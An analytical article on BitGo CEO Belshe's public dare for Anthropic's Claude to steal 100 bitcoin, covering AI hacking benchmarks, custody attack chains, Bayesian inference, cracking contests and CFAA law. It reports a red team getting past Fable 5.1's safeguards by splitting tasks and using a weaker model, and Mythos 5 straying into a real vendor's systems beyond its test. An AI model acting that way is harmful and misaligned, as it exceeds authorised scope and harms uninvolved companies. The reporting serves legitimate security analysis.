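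Mythos Preview may also have learned about some of these thefts in training, since the details of many are public. Every contract in the set had a flaw that thieves had already found, whereas a thief choosing among live contracts might pick one without a flaw. There were also no defenders to evade, but that is realistic because many contracts pay out automatically with nobody watching.

Newer results come from other kinds of software, such as the browsers and databases in which Astra found flaws. They suggest that later models would also find flaws in contracts that nobody has robbed yet, but they don't measure this.

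The SCONE-bench score is a poor guide to whether a model could break into Belshe's wallet. A thief can read a typical contract's code, copy it to a private machine and practise there until an attack works. The real contract will then pay out to anyone who sends it the right instructions. The rule guarding a two-of-three bitcoin wallet is a few lines long and requires only two valid signatures, so there is hardly any logic to exploit. A model can't reach an offline key over a network, so it can't probe the key or tell whether it is getting closer. The most promising targets are the software and people around the key, but the model can't practise on a copy of those.

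Michael Egorov, founder of Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts, drew roughly this distinction when he predicted fewer hacks of contracts but more thefts of multi-signature keys through operational lapses. The first prediction makes sense if developers use the same models to check their code before putting money into it. The second fits the robberies of Bitfinex and Bybit, where thieves exploited how people handled keys and approvals.

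Egorov may be too optimistic about contracts, because developers often can't change them once they are live, which leaves old flaws open to newer models. His argument about keys is more persuasive, but it shouldn't reassure BitGo. If AI makes contracts harder to exploit, thieves have more reason to study custodians. An AI agent could search hundreds of companies at once for the careless habits he has in mind, such as a reused passphrase or a limit that anyone with a login can raise.

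### Did Anthropic oversell Mythos?

Belshe's complaint about marketing is part of an argument that began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. It said it would not describe over 99% of the flaws the model had found because they were still unpatched. Withholding those details was responsible, but it meant outsiders had to take most of the claim on trust.

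flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that Anthropic's 244-page system card gave only seven pages to the claim that the model was too dangerous to release. Those pages did not mention fuzzers, the standard automated tools for finding such flaws, and did not use the usual catalogue numbers or severity scores. A reader couldn't tell how much of the work an existing tool would have done. This was a fair criticism of the document, and vague documentation does invite suspicion, but a badly documented ability can still be real.

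The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program included in many other products, gave a better reason for doubt. They had already checked their code with several AI tools when Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, said that even some small models anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code, but AISLE's result still weakens the idea that only Mythos could detect these flaws.

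The most dramatic statistic on Anthropic's side is the rise in reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Reports were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch AI points out that Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of the model at the time. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

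The evidence on exploits favours Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Comparisons that found the two models equal often used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

Outside companies also reported good results. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite human researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Glasswing partners have some incentive to speak well of a model they got early, but Mozilla's qualification and curl's complaint suggest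 that participants felt free to criticize it.

Epoch AI judged Mythos, the model Anthropic announced in April, to be a clear advance in exploitation and an uncertain one in discovery, and that still seems right. The question matters somewhat less now, because AISI, which doesn't sell Claude or Astra, has watched OpenAI's models take over a hardened network that AISI expected to last the year. Criticisms of Anthropic's April publicity, even if all of them are correct, don't explain that result.

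Sceptics also asked why no catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5 if the models are so dangerous. Safeguards are probably part of the answer. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to try to get around the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the generally available counterpart to Mythos 5.1. After about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, the testers had not got a working exploit in any task from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they got one by splitting the work into pieces that looked harmless and having a weaker model supply the dangerous parts.

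That protection depends on the company that runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and strip its safeguards. AISI figures in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* put these models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Belshe challenged only Anthropic, but the wallet's address is public, and by then any thief could try to steal the bitcoin with a model as capable as those that solved Zero Energy.

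### An attack on BitGo, link by link

If the 100 bitcoin are in a hot self-custody wallet, the thief has to compromise the computer where somebody signs, take the user key when the passphrase unlocks it, and get BitGo to add its signature. Models have done the first step against hardened browsers and operating systems, in tests with no defenders. An intruder with full control of the machine should then be able to take the key by waiting for the owner to type the passphrase. Getting BitGo's signature depends on the wallet's policies. If the stolen login could change them, as apparently happened at Bitfinex, an AI agent wouldn't need any new ability. If a change needed a second person's approval or a day's delay, the agent would have to fool somebody or stay hidden, and there is no good evidence that it could.

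If a wallet is in full custody, the skills models have demonstrated would get a thief into BitGo's office network at best, and perhaps only if nobody was watching the network. The thief would then still have to get past BitGo's two operators or tamper with the software that prepares transfers for the offline machines. A model like Astra seems easily capable of writing the code for that tampering. But no published test has shown a model getting such a change past the people who maintain and use a custodian's signing software, and no model has been shown to be able to extract a key from a vault machine it cannot connect to.

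## What does it show if the coins stay where they are, or move?

An untouched wallet shows very little about Claude's hacking ability, because there is no sign that Anthropic has tried to empty it. A transfer wouldn't show much either unless somebody could establish who made it.

Belshe's short post doesn't spell out an argument. To get from his dare to the conclusion that the "hacking monster" talk is overblown, a reader has to supply something like this:

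1. A model as dangerous as the publicity suggests could take the 100 bitcoin.
2. If Claude could take them, Anthropic would have had it do so when challenged.
3. The coins have not moved.
4. So Claude is not that dangerous.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. The safest premise is that the coins have not moved, since nobody has reported a transfer. The other two are much less certain.

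A model could fail to take the coins and still be dangerous, because they are only one target and a very hard one. Grigera Naón reported that thieves carried out 207 attacks on cryptocurrency in the first half of 2026, the most that TRM Labs has recorded in any half-year, and stole about $972 million. That is about $4.7 million per attack, less than Belshe's prize. A model that could do only what those thieves did would be a serious danger, and it might still be unable to get keys out of a vault. The Coldcard thieves did not take Belshe's 100 bitcoin, but they did harm by stealing some 1,800 from other people in the days around his post.

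It is more reasonable to adopt a weaker version of the premise, that if AI models could easily rob professional custodians, some custodians would probably have lost money that way. IBTimes UK noted in August that there was no public evidence of an AI system independently breaking into an institutional custody platform. This lack of known thefts is better evidence than a single untouched wallet, because thieves attack custodians all the time without a public challenge. But most thieves didn't have Anthropic's best models without safeguards, so it is only modest evidence about what those models could do.

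The weakest premise is that Anthropic would have tried to take the coins. It had just apologised for three break-ins, and taking somebody's bitcoin is legally risky even when he has asked for it. The $6.3 million prize was also trivial for a company heading for what CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls a "massive IPO", and a public theft could easily have cost Anthropic more than that by causing trouble with investors.

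The autumn's cryptographic discoveries show how AI companies tend to handle a dangerous ability. They privately told the American government about weaknesses in encryption currently in use, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Anthropic also sent its separate results on lattices to outside reviewers on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them, Financial Watch reported. These cases show that a company can have an alarming ability and choose not to demonstrate it on someone else's property, but they don't show that Claude could have taken the coins.

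Some commentators skipped this premise. NDTV's *'Steal 100 Bitcoin': BitGo CEO Challenges Claude To Hack $6.3 Million Wallet* quotes Abhishek Bhilwaria, a partner at an Indian mutual fund distributor, as saying that the coins remain untouched because moving them would require compromising BitGo's multi-signature security. That may be so, but if nobody tried to take them, they would have remained untouched even in a much less secure wallet.

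### How far should an untouched wallet change anyone's mind?

Suppose someone begins with a 20% belief that Claude could take the coins, and thinks that an able Claude would succeed in half of its attempts. These inputs are purely illustrative. Let a be the chance that Anthropic makes an attempt. To keep the sum simple, assume that a Claude without the ability never succeeds, that no other thief takes the coins, and that the owner leaves them alone. Then:

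Chance of an untouched wallet if Claude is able: 1 − 0.5a

Chance of an untouched wallet if it is not: 1

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new belief that Claude is able:

0.2(1 − 0.5a) ÷ [0.2(1 − 0.5a) + 0.8]

If Anthropic is certain to try, a = 1:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.111

If there is a 1% chance that it tries, a = 0.01:

0.199 ÷ (0.199 + 0.8) ≈ 0.199

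So the untouched wallet lowers the belief from 20% to about 11% if an attempt is certain, but only to about 19.9% if an attempt is very unlikely. The table also includes some chances of an attempt between these two, and a more capable Claude that succeeds nine times in ten.

| Chance that Anthropic tries | New belief, if an able Claude succeeds 50% of the time | New belief, if it succeeds 90% of the time |
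|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 12.1% |
| 10% | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| 1% | 19.9% | 19.9% |

If Anthropic were certain to attempt the theft, what an untouched wallet shows would depend heavily on how good a capable Claude would be at stealing the coins. If the chance of an attempt were only 1%, that would hardly matter. People who agree about Claude's abilities may therefore still disagree about what the untouched wallet shows, because they disagree about how likely Anthropic is to try.

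Belshe's supporters could reply that Anthropic's failure to try is itself revealing, since a company that expected to win would be more tempted. That is fair, but the effect is tiny if even a confident Anthropic would almost certainly have declined. Say the chance of an attempt is 2% if Claude is able and 1% if it isn't. Seeing no attempt then gives:

(0.2 × 0.98) ÷ [(0.2 × 0.98) + (0.8 × 0.99)] ≈ 0.198

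The belief drops from 20% to 19.8%.

### If the coins moved

A transfer would appear on the ledger within minutes, with its amount and destination, but the ledger would not show whether Claude, a human thief, a BitGo insider or the owner had moved the coins. *Coldcard Bitcoin Thief Likely Used Top Blockchain Services Provider* (DiSalvo, 2026) quotes Galaxy Research as saying of the Coldcard thefts that an attack on the ledger "looks the same as if a coin owner chose to move coins". In an article about a ransom demand, Fortune (2026) explained that an address alone does not reveal who controls it, though forensic firms can usually find clues, such as a payment to or from a business that knows its customer's identity.

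DiSalvo also describes how Clay Garrett, an engineer at the payments company Block, spotted an odd pattern in the transfers of one of the Coldcard thieves and suspected that the thief was looking up victims' addresses through a commercial service. The thief did have a paid account with one, but it took evidence from outside the ledger to confirm this.

Even counting the thieves was difficult. Galaxy Research first identified a handful of coordinated operators, and by 4 August it estimated that there were at least 15 separate attackers. In September it found another 58 addresses whose owners had probably been robbed. Nobody had recognised these apparent thefts before, although they were recorded on a public ledger. According to The Block's *Coldcard exploiter moves 45% of funds stolen from 'Wave 3' attacks* (2026), Galaxy found the addresses because a thief had spent coins from them together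 with others he had stolen, which suggests that the same person controlled both.

BitGo would presumably recognise a theft from Belshe's wallet at once, because it would know whether the owner had ordered the transfer. If it confirmed a theft, people should believe it, since a custodian has strong reasons not to admit one. They still wouldn't know who the thief was.

Take some more invented figures. Over a given period, let there be a 1% chance that an outside thief takes the coins and a 0.5% chance that an insider does. Keep the earlier inputs for Claude, with a 1% chance of an attempt. The chance that Claude takes them is then 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If BitGo confirms a theft and nothing else is known, the chance that Claude did it for Anthropic is:

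0.1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.06

The chance of a theft is 2% if Claude is able and 1.5% if it isn't, so the belief that Claude is able becomes:

(0.2 × 0.02) ÷ [(0.2 × 0.02) + (0.8 × 0.015)] = 0.25

An unexplained theft of $6.3 million would thus raise the belief from 20% to only 25%. Headline writers would probably be less restrained.

Anthropic could tie the theft to itself by announcing a destination address beforehand and having the coins arrive there, but that wouldn't show how much of the work Claude had done. A researcher gave Claude occasional guidance during its attack on HAWK, and a team that badly wanted the bitcoin might give it a lot more. Outsiders would need the complete logs to tell a theft by Claude from a theft by Anthropic's security staff with Claude's help.

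### What the dare gets right

Belshe's challenge does have advantages over the tests that AI companies run. The wallet is a real target, not an exercise, and real people presumably manage it. Its weaknesses, if any, are unlikely to be in a model's training data. The result would also be public, so anyone could check the ledger without trusting either company's account of its own product. And Belshe stands to lose $6.3 million, plus clients, if he is wrong, while a company that publishes a benchmark score risks much less.

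No company's own benchmark offers all of this. Even the independent Zero Energy test had no human defenders, and nobody lost anything when the models succeeded. If Claude took the coins and Anthropic could prove it, Belshe's challenge would be a more impressive demonstration than any test result published so far. But if the coins stay where they are, that is very weak evidence that Claude can't take them, even though people have been reading the challenge that way.

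### Schneier on cracking contests

Security companies were making this mistake decades ago. They offered money to anyone who could break their product, and when nobody collected, they cited that as proof of its strength. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) argued that such contests are usually unfair, that their organisers don't control the analysis, and that the prizes are poor incentives.

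His best example is FEAL, an encryption algorithm from the 1980s. Its designers published a file of encrypted text and offered a prize to the first person to decipher it. Nobody won, but cryptographers broke the algorithm repeatedly by several methods, and everyone eventually agreed that it was badly flawed.

Schneier used "unfair" mainly to mean that the attacker isn't told enough and that only one kind of success counts. In serious analysis, the attacker knows everything except the secret, and a partial break counts as a finding. Belshe did not say what kind of wallet he had used, and only a completed theft would show up on the ledger. The address would look the same whether a model had obtained one of the two signatures or done nothing.

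Schneier objects that the analysis is uncontrolled, since ten people working 100 hours each may have done 1,000 hours of analysis or may all have tried the same things. The problem is worse with Belshe's wallet, because nobody has published even a count of attempts. Zengo's contest had a milder version of it, because very few of the 200 attempts by strangers may have come from anyone competent.

Schneier's complaint about prizes fits this challenge less well. He valued a competent analyst's time at $125 an hour, so $10,000 bought two weeks, and he thought a prize started to become interesting at $1 million. At the same rate, $6.3 million would buy about 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. He also worried that the sponsor might refuse to pay, but whoever moves the coins already has the money.

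A large prize still may not tempt the people most able to win it. Schneier imagines offering $10,000 to anyone who breaks into his home and steals a book. A burglar might get in but decide to return when there was something better to take. A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), added that capable attackers often won't report a success, because they can earn more by waiting until the product is in use. Belshe's prize is a tiny fraction of the assets in BitGo's care, so a thief who found a way into its vaults would be foolish to use it first on the one wallet everybody was watching.

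The Coldcard thefts show that an undisturbed wallet can still be insecure. Some of the flawed wallets may have held their coins safely for up to five years. Galaxy Research describes an owner who kept his Coldcard in a bank's safe-deposit box, never connected it to the internet, and lost 18.25 bitcoin in seven minutes. Before the theft, the ledger provided the same kind of evidence for his wallet's security as for Belshe's.

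Schneier did approve of some contests, such as the RSA factoring challenges, in which anyone could see the exact problem and many researchers already wanted to solve it. He also ran a contest for his own cipher, Twofish, that paid for the best criticism, even if it didn't break the cipher. He thought people should trust a system according to how much expert analysis it has survived.

He was writing about whether products are secure, but his argument is an even stronger objection to the claim that an attacker is weak. A contest open to everybody will attract at least some attempts, but Belshe challenged only one company, so his result depends almost entirely on whether that company took part.

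### The "unhackable" Bitfi wallet

In July 2018 a company called Bitfi began selling a cryptocurrency wallet, a phone-like device that it described as unhackable. Its best-known backer, the antivirus software pioneer John McAfee, promised $100,000 to anyone who could hack the wallet. Bitfi then offered $250,000 of its own, as The Register (2018) reported.

Accounts of the larger bounty seem to conflict. Nspirement says participants had to buy a device preloaded with coins and empty it, and could use any attack, including one on Bitfi's servers. The security researcher Andrew Tierney, who writes as Cybergibbons (2018), called the bounty a sham because it covered only one attack, recovering the key from a genuine, unaltered device. The device needed a passphrase from the owner and didn't store the key.

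Both accounts could be right. Bitfi may have allowed any method and still set a goal that ruled most of them out. Outside the contest, a thief could tamper with a Bitfi before it reached its owner and wait for him to type the passphrase, but a contestant who bought a preloaded device had no owner who would type it.

Entering cost $170, including $50 for the preloading (Munro, 2018, *“Unhackable” Bitfi crypto wallet*). Munro's colleagues at the security firm Pen Test Partners bought some devices and found that they were essentially cut-down Android phones with perhaps $35 of parts. Researchers soon had the video game Doom running on one. On 13 August, they sent signed transactions from a device despite its protections, and claimed a separate $10,000 bounty (The Next Web, 2018, *John McAfee’s ‘unhackable’ cryptocurrency wallet has been hacked (again)*).

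Bitfi maintained that attacks on the operating system did not meet the terms of the main bounty. RICentral quotes a critic who saw no evidence that the company had ever shipped a bounty device to a researcher. Without a device, no one could have won the prize. No one is reported to have collected the $250,000.

Some observers drew the conclusion that Bitfi wanted. The security company Swascan wrote that one could believe the wallet was unhackable, since no hacker had claimed to have taken the coins. Within weeks, Bitfi had closed its bounties and stopped calling the wallet unhackable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bitfi Retracts ‘Unhackable’ Claims* reports that it did so after a researcher demonstrated another successful attack, and that its new security manager was confirming the flaws researchers had found.

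Belshe's dare is better than Bitfi's in some ways, because he never called the wallet unhackable and didn't rule out any method. But the researchers who exposed Bitfi could buy the product and take it apart. Nobody can do that with BitGo's vaults and staff, so BitGo's critics have much less chance of finding a flaw while the prize goes unclaimed.

### A test that would answer the question

Tierney proposed fairer terms for testing Bitfi's wallet. Researchers would give three devices, a laptop and a Wi-Fi access point to a trusted intermediary, such as a lawyer or judge, who would follow the public instructions to load $1 million onto each device. The sums were unrealistic for a small company, but the design was sensible because it would have tested the wallet in use and put a neutral person in charge.

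A test of Claude could use a replica of a custodian's system, or a real custodian that consents. A replica is safer, but it would need people doing ordinary custody work and a security team that doesn't know when the attack is coming. Without them, the test would leave out the obstacles about which there is least evidence. A written scope should state whether Claude may deceive staff or attack suppliers, and when it must stop. The testers should report results separately for hot, cold and full custody wallets, and record partial successes, such as a stolen login or one signature out of two.

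They should fix the budget and the number of attempts in advance, because a single failure is nearly worthless. The highest success rate p that would still produce n straight failures one time in 20 satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For one attempt, p is 95%. For ten it is about 26%, and for 30 it is about 9.5%. So even 30 failures in a row would be compatible with a thief who succeeds once in every 11 tries, a rate that would worry any custodian. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they wouldn't be if the same operator took all 30 video calls and grew suspicious. The testers would need fresh staff or long gaps between attempts, which would probably cost far more than running the model.

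A human red team should attack the same system with the same time and money. If the people stole the coins in six of 30 attempts and Claude in none, that would be decent evidence that Claude was worse at the theft. If both failed every time, the test would show that the system was hard to rob but reveal little about Claude. A group of people using Claude would be worth adding, since real criminals are unlikely to leave Claude to work alone.

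A mathematical attack can be tested without a custodian. Someone could publish public keys on a series of elliptic curves of increasing size, with no coins attached, and invite anyone to find the private keys. This would resemble the RSA challenges that Schneier considered fair, and it would give some warning before an attack worked on a curve of the size that Bitcoin uses.

For the custody test, a neutral organisation should hold complete logs from both sides, including every instruction a person gave Claude. It should publish the number of successes and failures whatever the result, but it could withhold the details of any flaw until the custodian had fixed it. Both companies would have to give up control of the results before the first attempt, because Anthropic would be tempted to hide repeated failures and BitGo to hide even one success.

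## Could Anthropic have accepted the challenge lawfully?

Anthropic probably could not have lawfully accepted the challenge based on Belshe's post alone. It could have done so under a signed agreement with BitGo, provided that Claude stayed away from the computers of anyone who hadn't signed.

The main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the American anti-hacking statute of 1986. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" and obtain information from it, and has separate offences for fraud and damage. Victims can also sue. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what they have to prove, including a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Congress never defined "without authorization", so the courts have had to decide who can give permission and how.

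The Supreme Court settled part of this in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His job gave him access to the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held six to three that he had not violated the CFAA, comparing access to a gate that is either up or down. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), someone who may obtain information for one purpose does not break this law by obtaining it for another.

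If Belshe's post authorized the access, it wouldn't matter that Anthropic mainly wanted to win an argument, but if it didn't, a worthy motive such as testing BitGo's security wouldn't make the access authorized. The Court left open whether written rules can limit authorization or only technical barriers can. That uncertainty would hardly help Anthropic, since anyone going after BitGo's keys would face many technical barriers.

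### Is "Go get it" permission?

Several facts support the argument that Anthropic had permission. Belshe runs BitGo, addressed Anthropic by name, pointed to particular coins and asked for a real attempt. Outsiders can usually assume that a chief executive speaks for the company, at least on ordinary business. The law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that CFAA liability also requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally. A jury might well doubt that engineers who took a written invitation at face value knew they lacked permission.

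"Go get it" in Belshe's post referred to the bitcoin, and he said nothing about the computers an attacker would have to go through to reach it. Even if the post gave permission to take the bitcoin, it left unsettled whether an attacker could also copy keys that protect other assets or go through customers' files, because it named no systems, methods or limits. It also reads as a taunt. Outsiders cannot assume that the chief executive of a listed custodian may approve a break-in alone, because that is not ordinary business.

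Anthropic could have cleared up the doubt by writing to BitGo's lawyers. Not asking would have weakened its defence, because courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Alston & Bird describe wilful blindness as consciously avoiding confirmation of facts that would show the conduct to be unlawful. If Anthropic had suspected that BitGo's lawyers would say no and started anyway, it would have struggled to plead an honest mistake. BitGo could also have withdrawn any permission at any time, and Belshe had set up no way of telling Anthropic to stop.

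The post is therefore some evidence of consent. It might deter a prosecutor, but a careful lawyer would want much more before letting Claude start.

### Whose consent BitGo could not give

BitGo can let testers into the computers it runs. It can also let them try to fool its employees at work, which is a common part of red-team exercises. But it can't give permission on behalf of other companies, and the easiest way to get the coins may be through one of them.

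BitGo's permission would not cover every method of stealing the bitcoin. If logging in to the wallet required a code sent by text message to a BitGo employee, Claude could call the telephone company, pretend to be the employee and persuade a clerk to move the number to a new SIM card. The next code would then arrive on a phone that Anthropic controlled. BitGo could have agreed in advance to let Anthropic use that code on BitGo's login page, but that agreement would not cover deceiving the telephone company's clerk, changing records on the telephone company's computers or taking the employee's phone number, which may be a personal one.

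The employee's signature wouldn't be enough either, because BitGo and its staff are only customers of the telephone company. In an earlier case, Facebook users had let a company called Power Ventures into their accounts, and a federal appeals court held that its access was unauthorised once it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the principle as letting platform operators revoke an outsider's access even when their users have agreed to it.

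Companies that invite hackers usually state this limit. GitHub, which hosts software projects, tells researchers that it cannot authorise out-of-scope testing on behalf of third parties. *Bug Bounty* from Phantom, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, excludes outside services that the wallet relies on unless the company has listed them as targets.

Some of these permissions would be easy to get. Cloud providers often publish rules that let customers test the machines they rent. A software supplier has much less reason to agree, since it would risk its reputation in someone else's dispute. Yet suppliers may be the best way in. The Bybit thieves compromised a developer at Safe, which supplied Bybit's wallet software.

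BitGo's other clients don't run its servers, so the CFAA probably doesn't require their consent to a test of those servers. But BitGo owes them duties under its contracts and as a regulated custodian. If Claude read their records or delayed their withdrawals while looking for Belshe's keys, the clients could reasonably complain that BitGo had risked their assets for publicity.

July's incidents suggest that this problem can arise in practice. Mythos 5 was trying to break into a fictional company and ended up inside the systems of a real security vendor, which permission from the intended target would not have covered.

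### Taking the coins

Permission to take the bitcoin is separate from permission to enter a computer. Theft generally means taking property without the owner's consent, and the post helps Anthropic more on this question because Belshe pointed to the coins and told the company to get them. Courts have generally treated an owner who actually agrees to the taking differently from one who leaves out bait to catch a thief, since bait gives the thief no defence. Belshe's words look more like agreement, if he meant them.

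The coins also have to belong to the chief executive. If they belong to BitGo, he offered more than $6 million of a listed company's money in a post on X, and shareholders might ask who approved it. An owner who agrees to let someone take coins also hasn't necessarily agreed to let them keep the coins, so Anthropic would have been wise to return them immediately.

Even with full permission to take the coins, Anthropic could have broken the law by stealing a telephone clerk's password to get them. Calculating the private keys from public information, if Claude could do it, might have been the easiest method to defend in court. Claude could then send the network a validly signed transfer without touching any computer that BitGo runs. The Bitcoin network accepts transfers from anybody, so it would be hard to say which computer Anthropic had accessed without authorisation. The dispute would then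 be mostly about whether the owner had agreed to the taking.

### The policy on good-faith research

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the findings primarily to make that type of system or its users safer.

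Motive matters under this policy, unlike in *Van Buren*, and the word "solely" would be a problem for Anthropic because the main purpose of an attempt on the wallet would have been to settle a public dispute about Claude. Anthropic could have strengthened its position by stopping as soon as it could sign a transfer and reporting the flaw to BitGo without taking the coins, but that would not have met the challenge.

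The department added that claiming to do research is "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith. Even for research that fits the definition, the policy covers only federal prosecution, as Harley Geiger of the security company Rapid7 pointed out (Carrier Management, 2022). Companies can still sue researchers under the CFAA, and local prosecutors can still bring charges under state law.

The policy appears to have survived the change of administration in 2025. In July of that year, the Department of Justice was still instructing prosecutors to comply with the section of their manual that contains it. But on 2 June 2026, two months before the dare, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally, and lists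 wire fraud and identity fraud alongside the CFAA. The order doesn't change what counts as illegal access or mention good-faith research. Still, it made August 2026 a bad time for an AI company to depend on how a prosecutor would interpret an ambiguous invitation.

### Bounties and contracts

Security researchers normally avoid this uncertainty by working under a bug bounty programme. The better programmes include a safe harbour, a written promise that the company won't take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. The promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, but the company that makes it is the most likely complainant.

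BitGo has two such programmes. The general one runs on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, and BitGo tells staff on a support page to send every outside report there. The *Security Policy* for BitGoJS, BitGo's public code library, includes the library in the Bugcrowd programme and refers researchers to the programme's brief for the safe-harbour terms.

The second programme opened on 17 March 2026 on Cantina, a rival platform. According to its published rules (BitGo, 2026), it covers the company's multi-signature contracts on Ethereum and its contracts for stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold a steady value. The rules do not list Bitcoin wallets.

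| | BitGo's Cantina bounty | Belshe's challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Ethereum multi-signature and stablecoin contracts | 100 bitcoin at a published address, in a BitGo wallet |
| Top reward | $75,000 | About $6.3 million, if the winner could keep it |
| Attacks on live systems | Forbidden | Apparently invited |
| Deceiving people | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| How far to go | The minimum needed to demonstrate the flaw | Take the coins |
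| Who may take part | Researchers who verify their identity and have never worked for BitGo | Anthropic |

Belshe's prize was 84 times the $75,000 top reward in BitGo's bounty program. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company that pays a bounty for a report keeps the money that could have been stolen. But $75,000 is low by industry standards for a flaw that would let a thief bypass multi-signature approval. Paxos, another cryptocurrency company, offers up to $1 million on the same platform. Researchers have still submitted more than 1,000 findings to BitGo, even though it asks for a $30 deposit, presumably to discourage junk.

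The Cantina rules don't apply to a bitcoin wallet, but a lawyer for BitGo would have quoted them. They show that when BitGo sets out terms properly, it forbids most of what its chief executive dared Anthropic to do. That would have made it harder for Anthropic to argue that it honestly thought BitGo welcomed attacks on its live systems.

Anthropic had a modest lawful option. It could have had Claude search a private copy of BitGoJS for flaws, using only its own machines, and reported any serious ones through Bugcrowd. Finding a serious flaw would have been a decent reply to Belshe, though it wouldn't have moved any coins.

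To attack the live wallet lawfully, Anthropic would have needed a red-team contract signed by someone with clear authority to bind BitGo. The contract would have to list the systems Claude could attack, the people it could try to deceive, the dates of the test, and the staff on both sides who could stop it. It would also have to specify what would happen to the coins and to any client data Claude came across. Any supplier within the scope would have to sign as well. Red teams routinely work under such terms, so Belshe could have offered them if he wanted Anthropic to accept.

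### Anthropic's own rules

A customer could not have settled the matter by asking the public version of Claude to try. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to break into computers without authorisation, so a customer would have the same doubts as Anthropic about whether Belshe's post gave it. Released models also have classifiers that check requests and answers in real time. Anthropic says these block prohibited activity such as developing malware and writing offensive exploits. Partners with access to Mythos 5 use it without those safeguards, and at the end of August Anthropic was still drafting containment and monitoring rules for them.

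Anthropic had paused its cyber evaluations on 23 July, nine days before the post. To accept the challenge immediately, it would have had to lift that pause while still finding out what had gone wrong. By 31 August it had resumed both its internal evaluations and those run by outside partners, though it gave no exact date for either.

The challenge would have been a poor fit for the conditions Anthropic set for restarting. Testers must give a list of permitted targets and actions to the model and to a monitor that can end the run, but Belshe had not specified any. The conditions also require confirmation that the task is solvable, which no one outside BitGo could provide.

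An attack on a live wallet would also have needed internet access, which Anthropic left open only for cases where it could reliably detect and halt a model that strayed. In October, after the further incidents on live websites, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its own evaluation staff could not then have attempted the challenge, whatever BitGo might have been willing to sign.

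These limits made sense for Anthropic. Accepting the dare would have meant deliberately using a model without safeguards to attack a real company, days after disclosing that this had happened by accident. It would also have given up Anthropic's best legal argument about what happened in July, that nobody at the company intended it.

### Who answers when a model breaks in?

Three days after Belshe's post, a federal appeals court ruled on a related question. The AI company Perplexity offers an agent that shops on Amazon through its customers' accounts. Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA, and in March a district judge ordered the company to stop. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, threw out the order. It held that the customers, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, quotes the court as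 calling the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes".

The court distinguished the Power Ventures case on the grounds that Perplexity's agent worked through the customer's own computer, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Cooley notes that an AI company might still be liable if its servers did connect directly, or if it had more control over the agent.

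The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused. It was concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. The court said it was not establishing a new legal regime for such agents. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw (2026) reported.

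This ruling would not have protected Anthropic if it had accepted the challenge. If an agent is a tool, the person who directs it is responsible for what it does, and Anthropic would have been both the developer and the user. Alston & Bird had similarly thought, a few days earlier, that a court would treat someone who intentionally directs an agent to hack the same as any other hacker.

The July break-ins are harder to fit into the statute. Nobody at Anthropic told Claude to attack real companies, and the staff believed it couldn't reach any. At the Perplexity hearing in June, a judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. If a model can't have intent in the legal sense, and its operators had none, it is hard to identify anyone who intentionally accessed the victims' computers.

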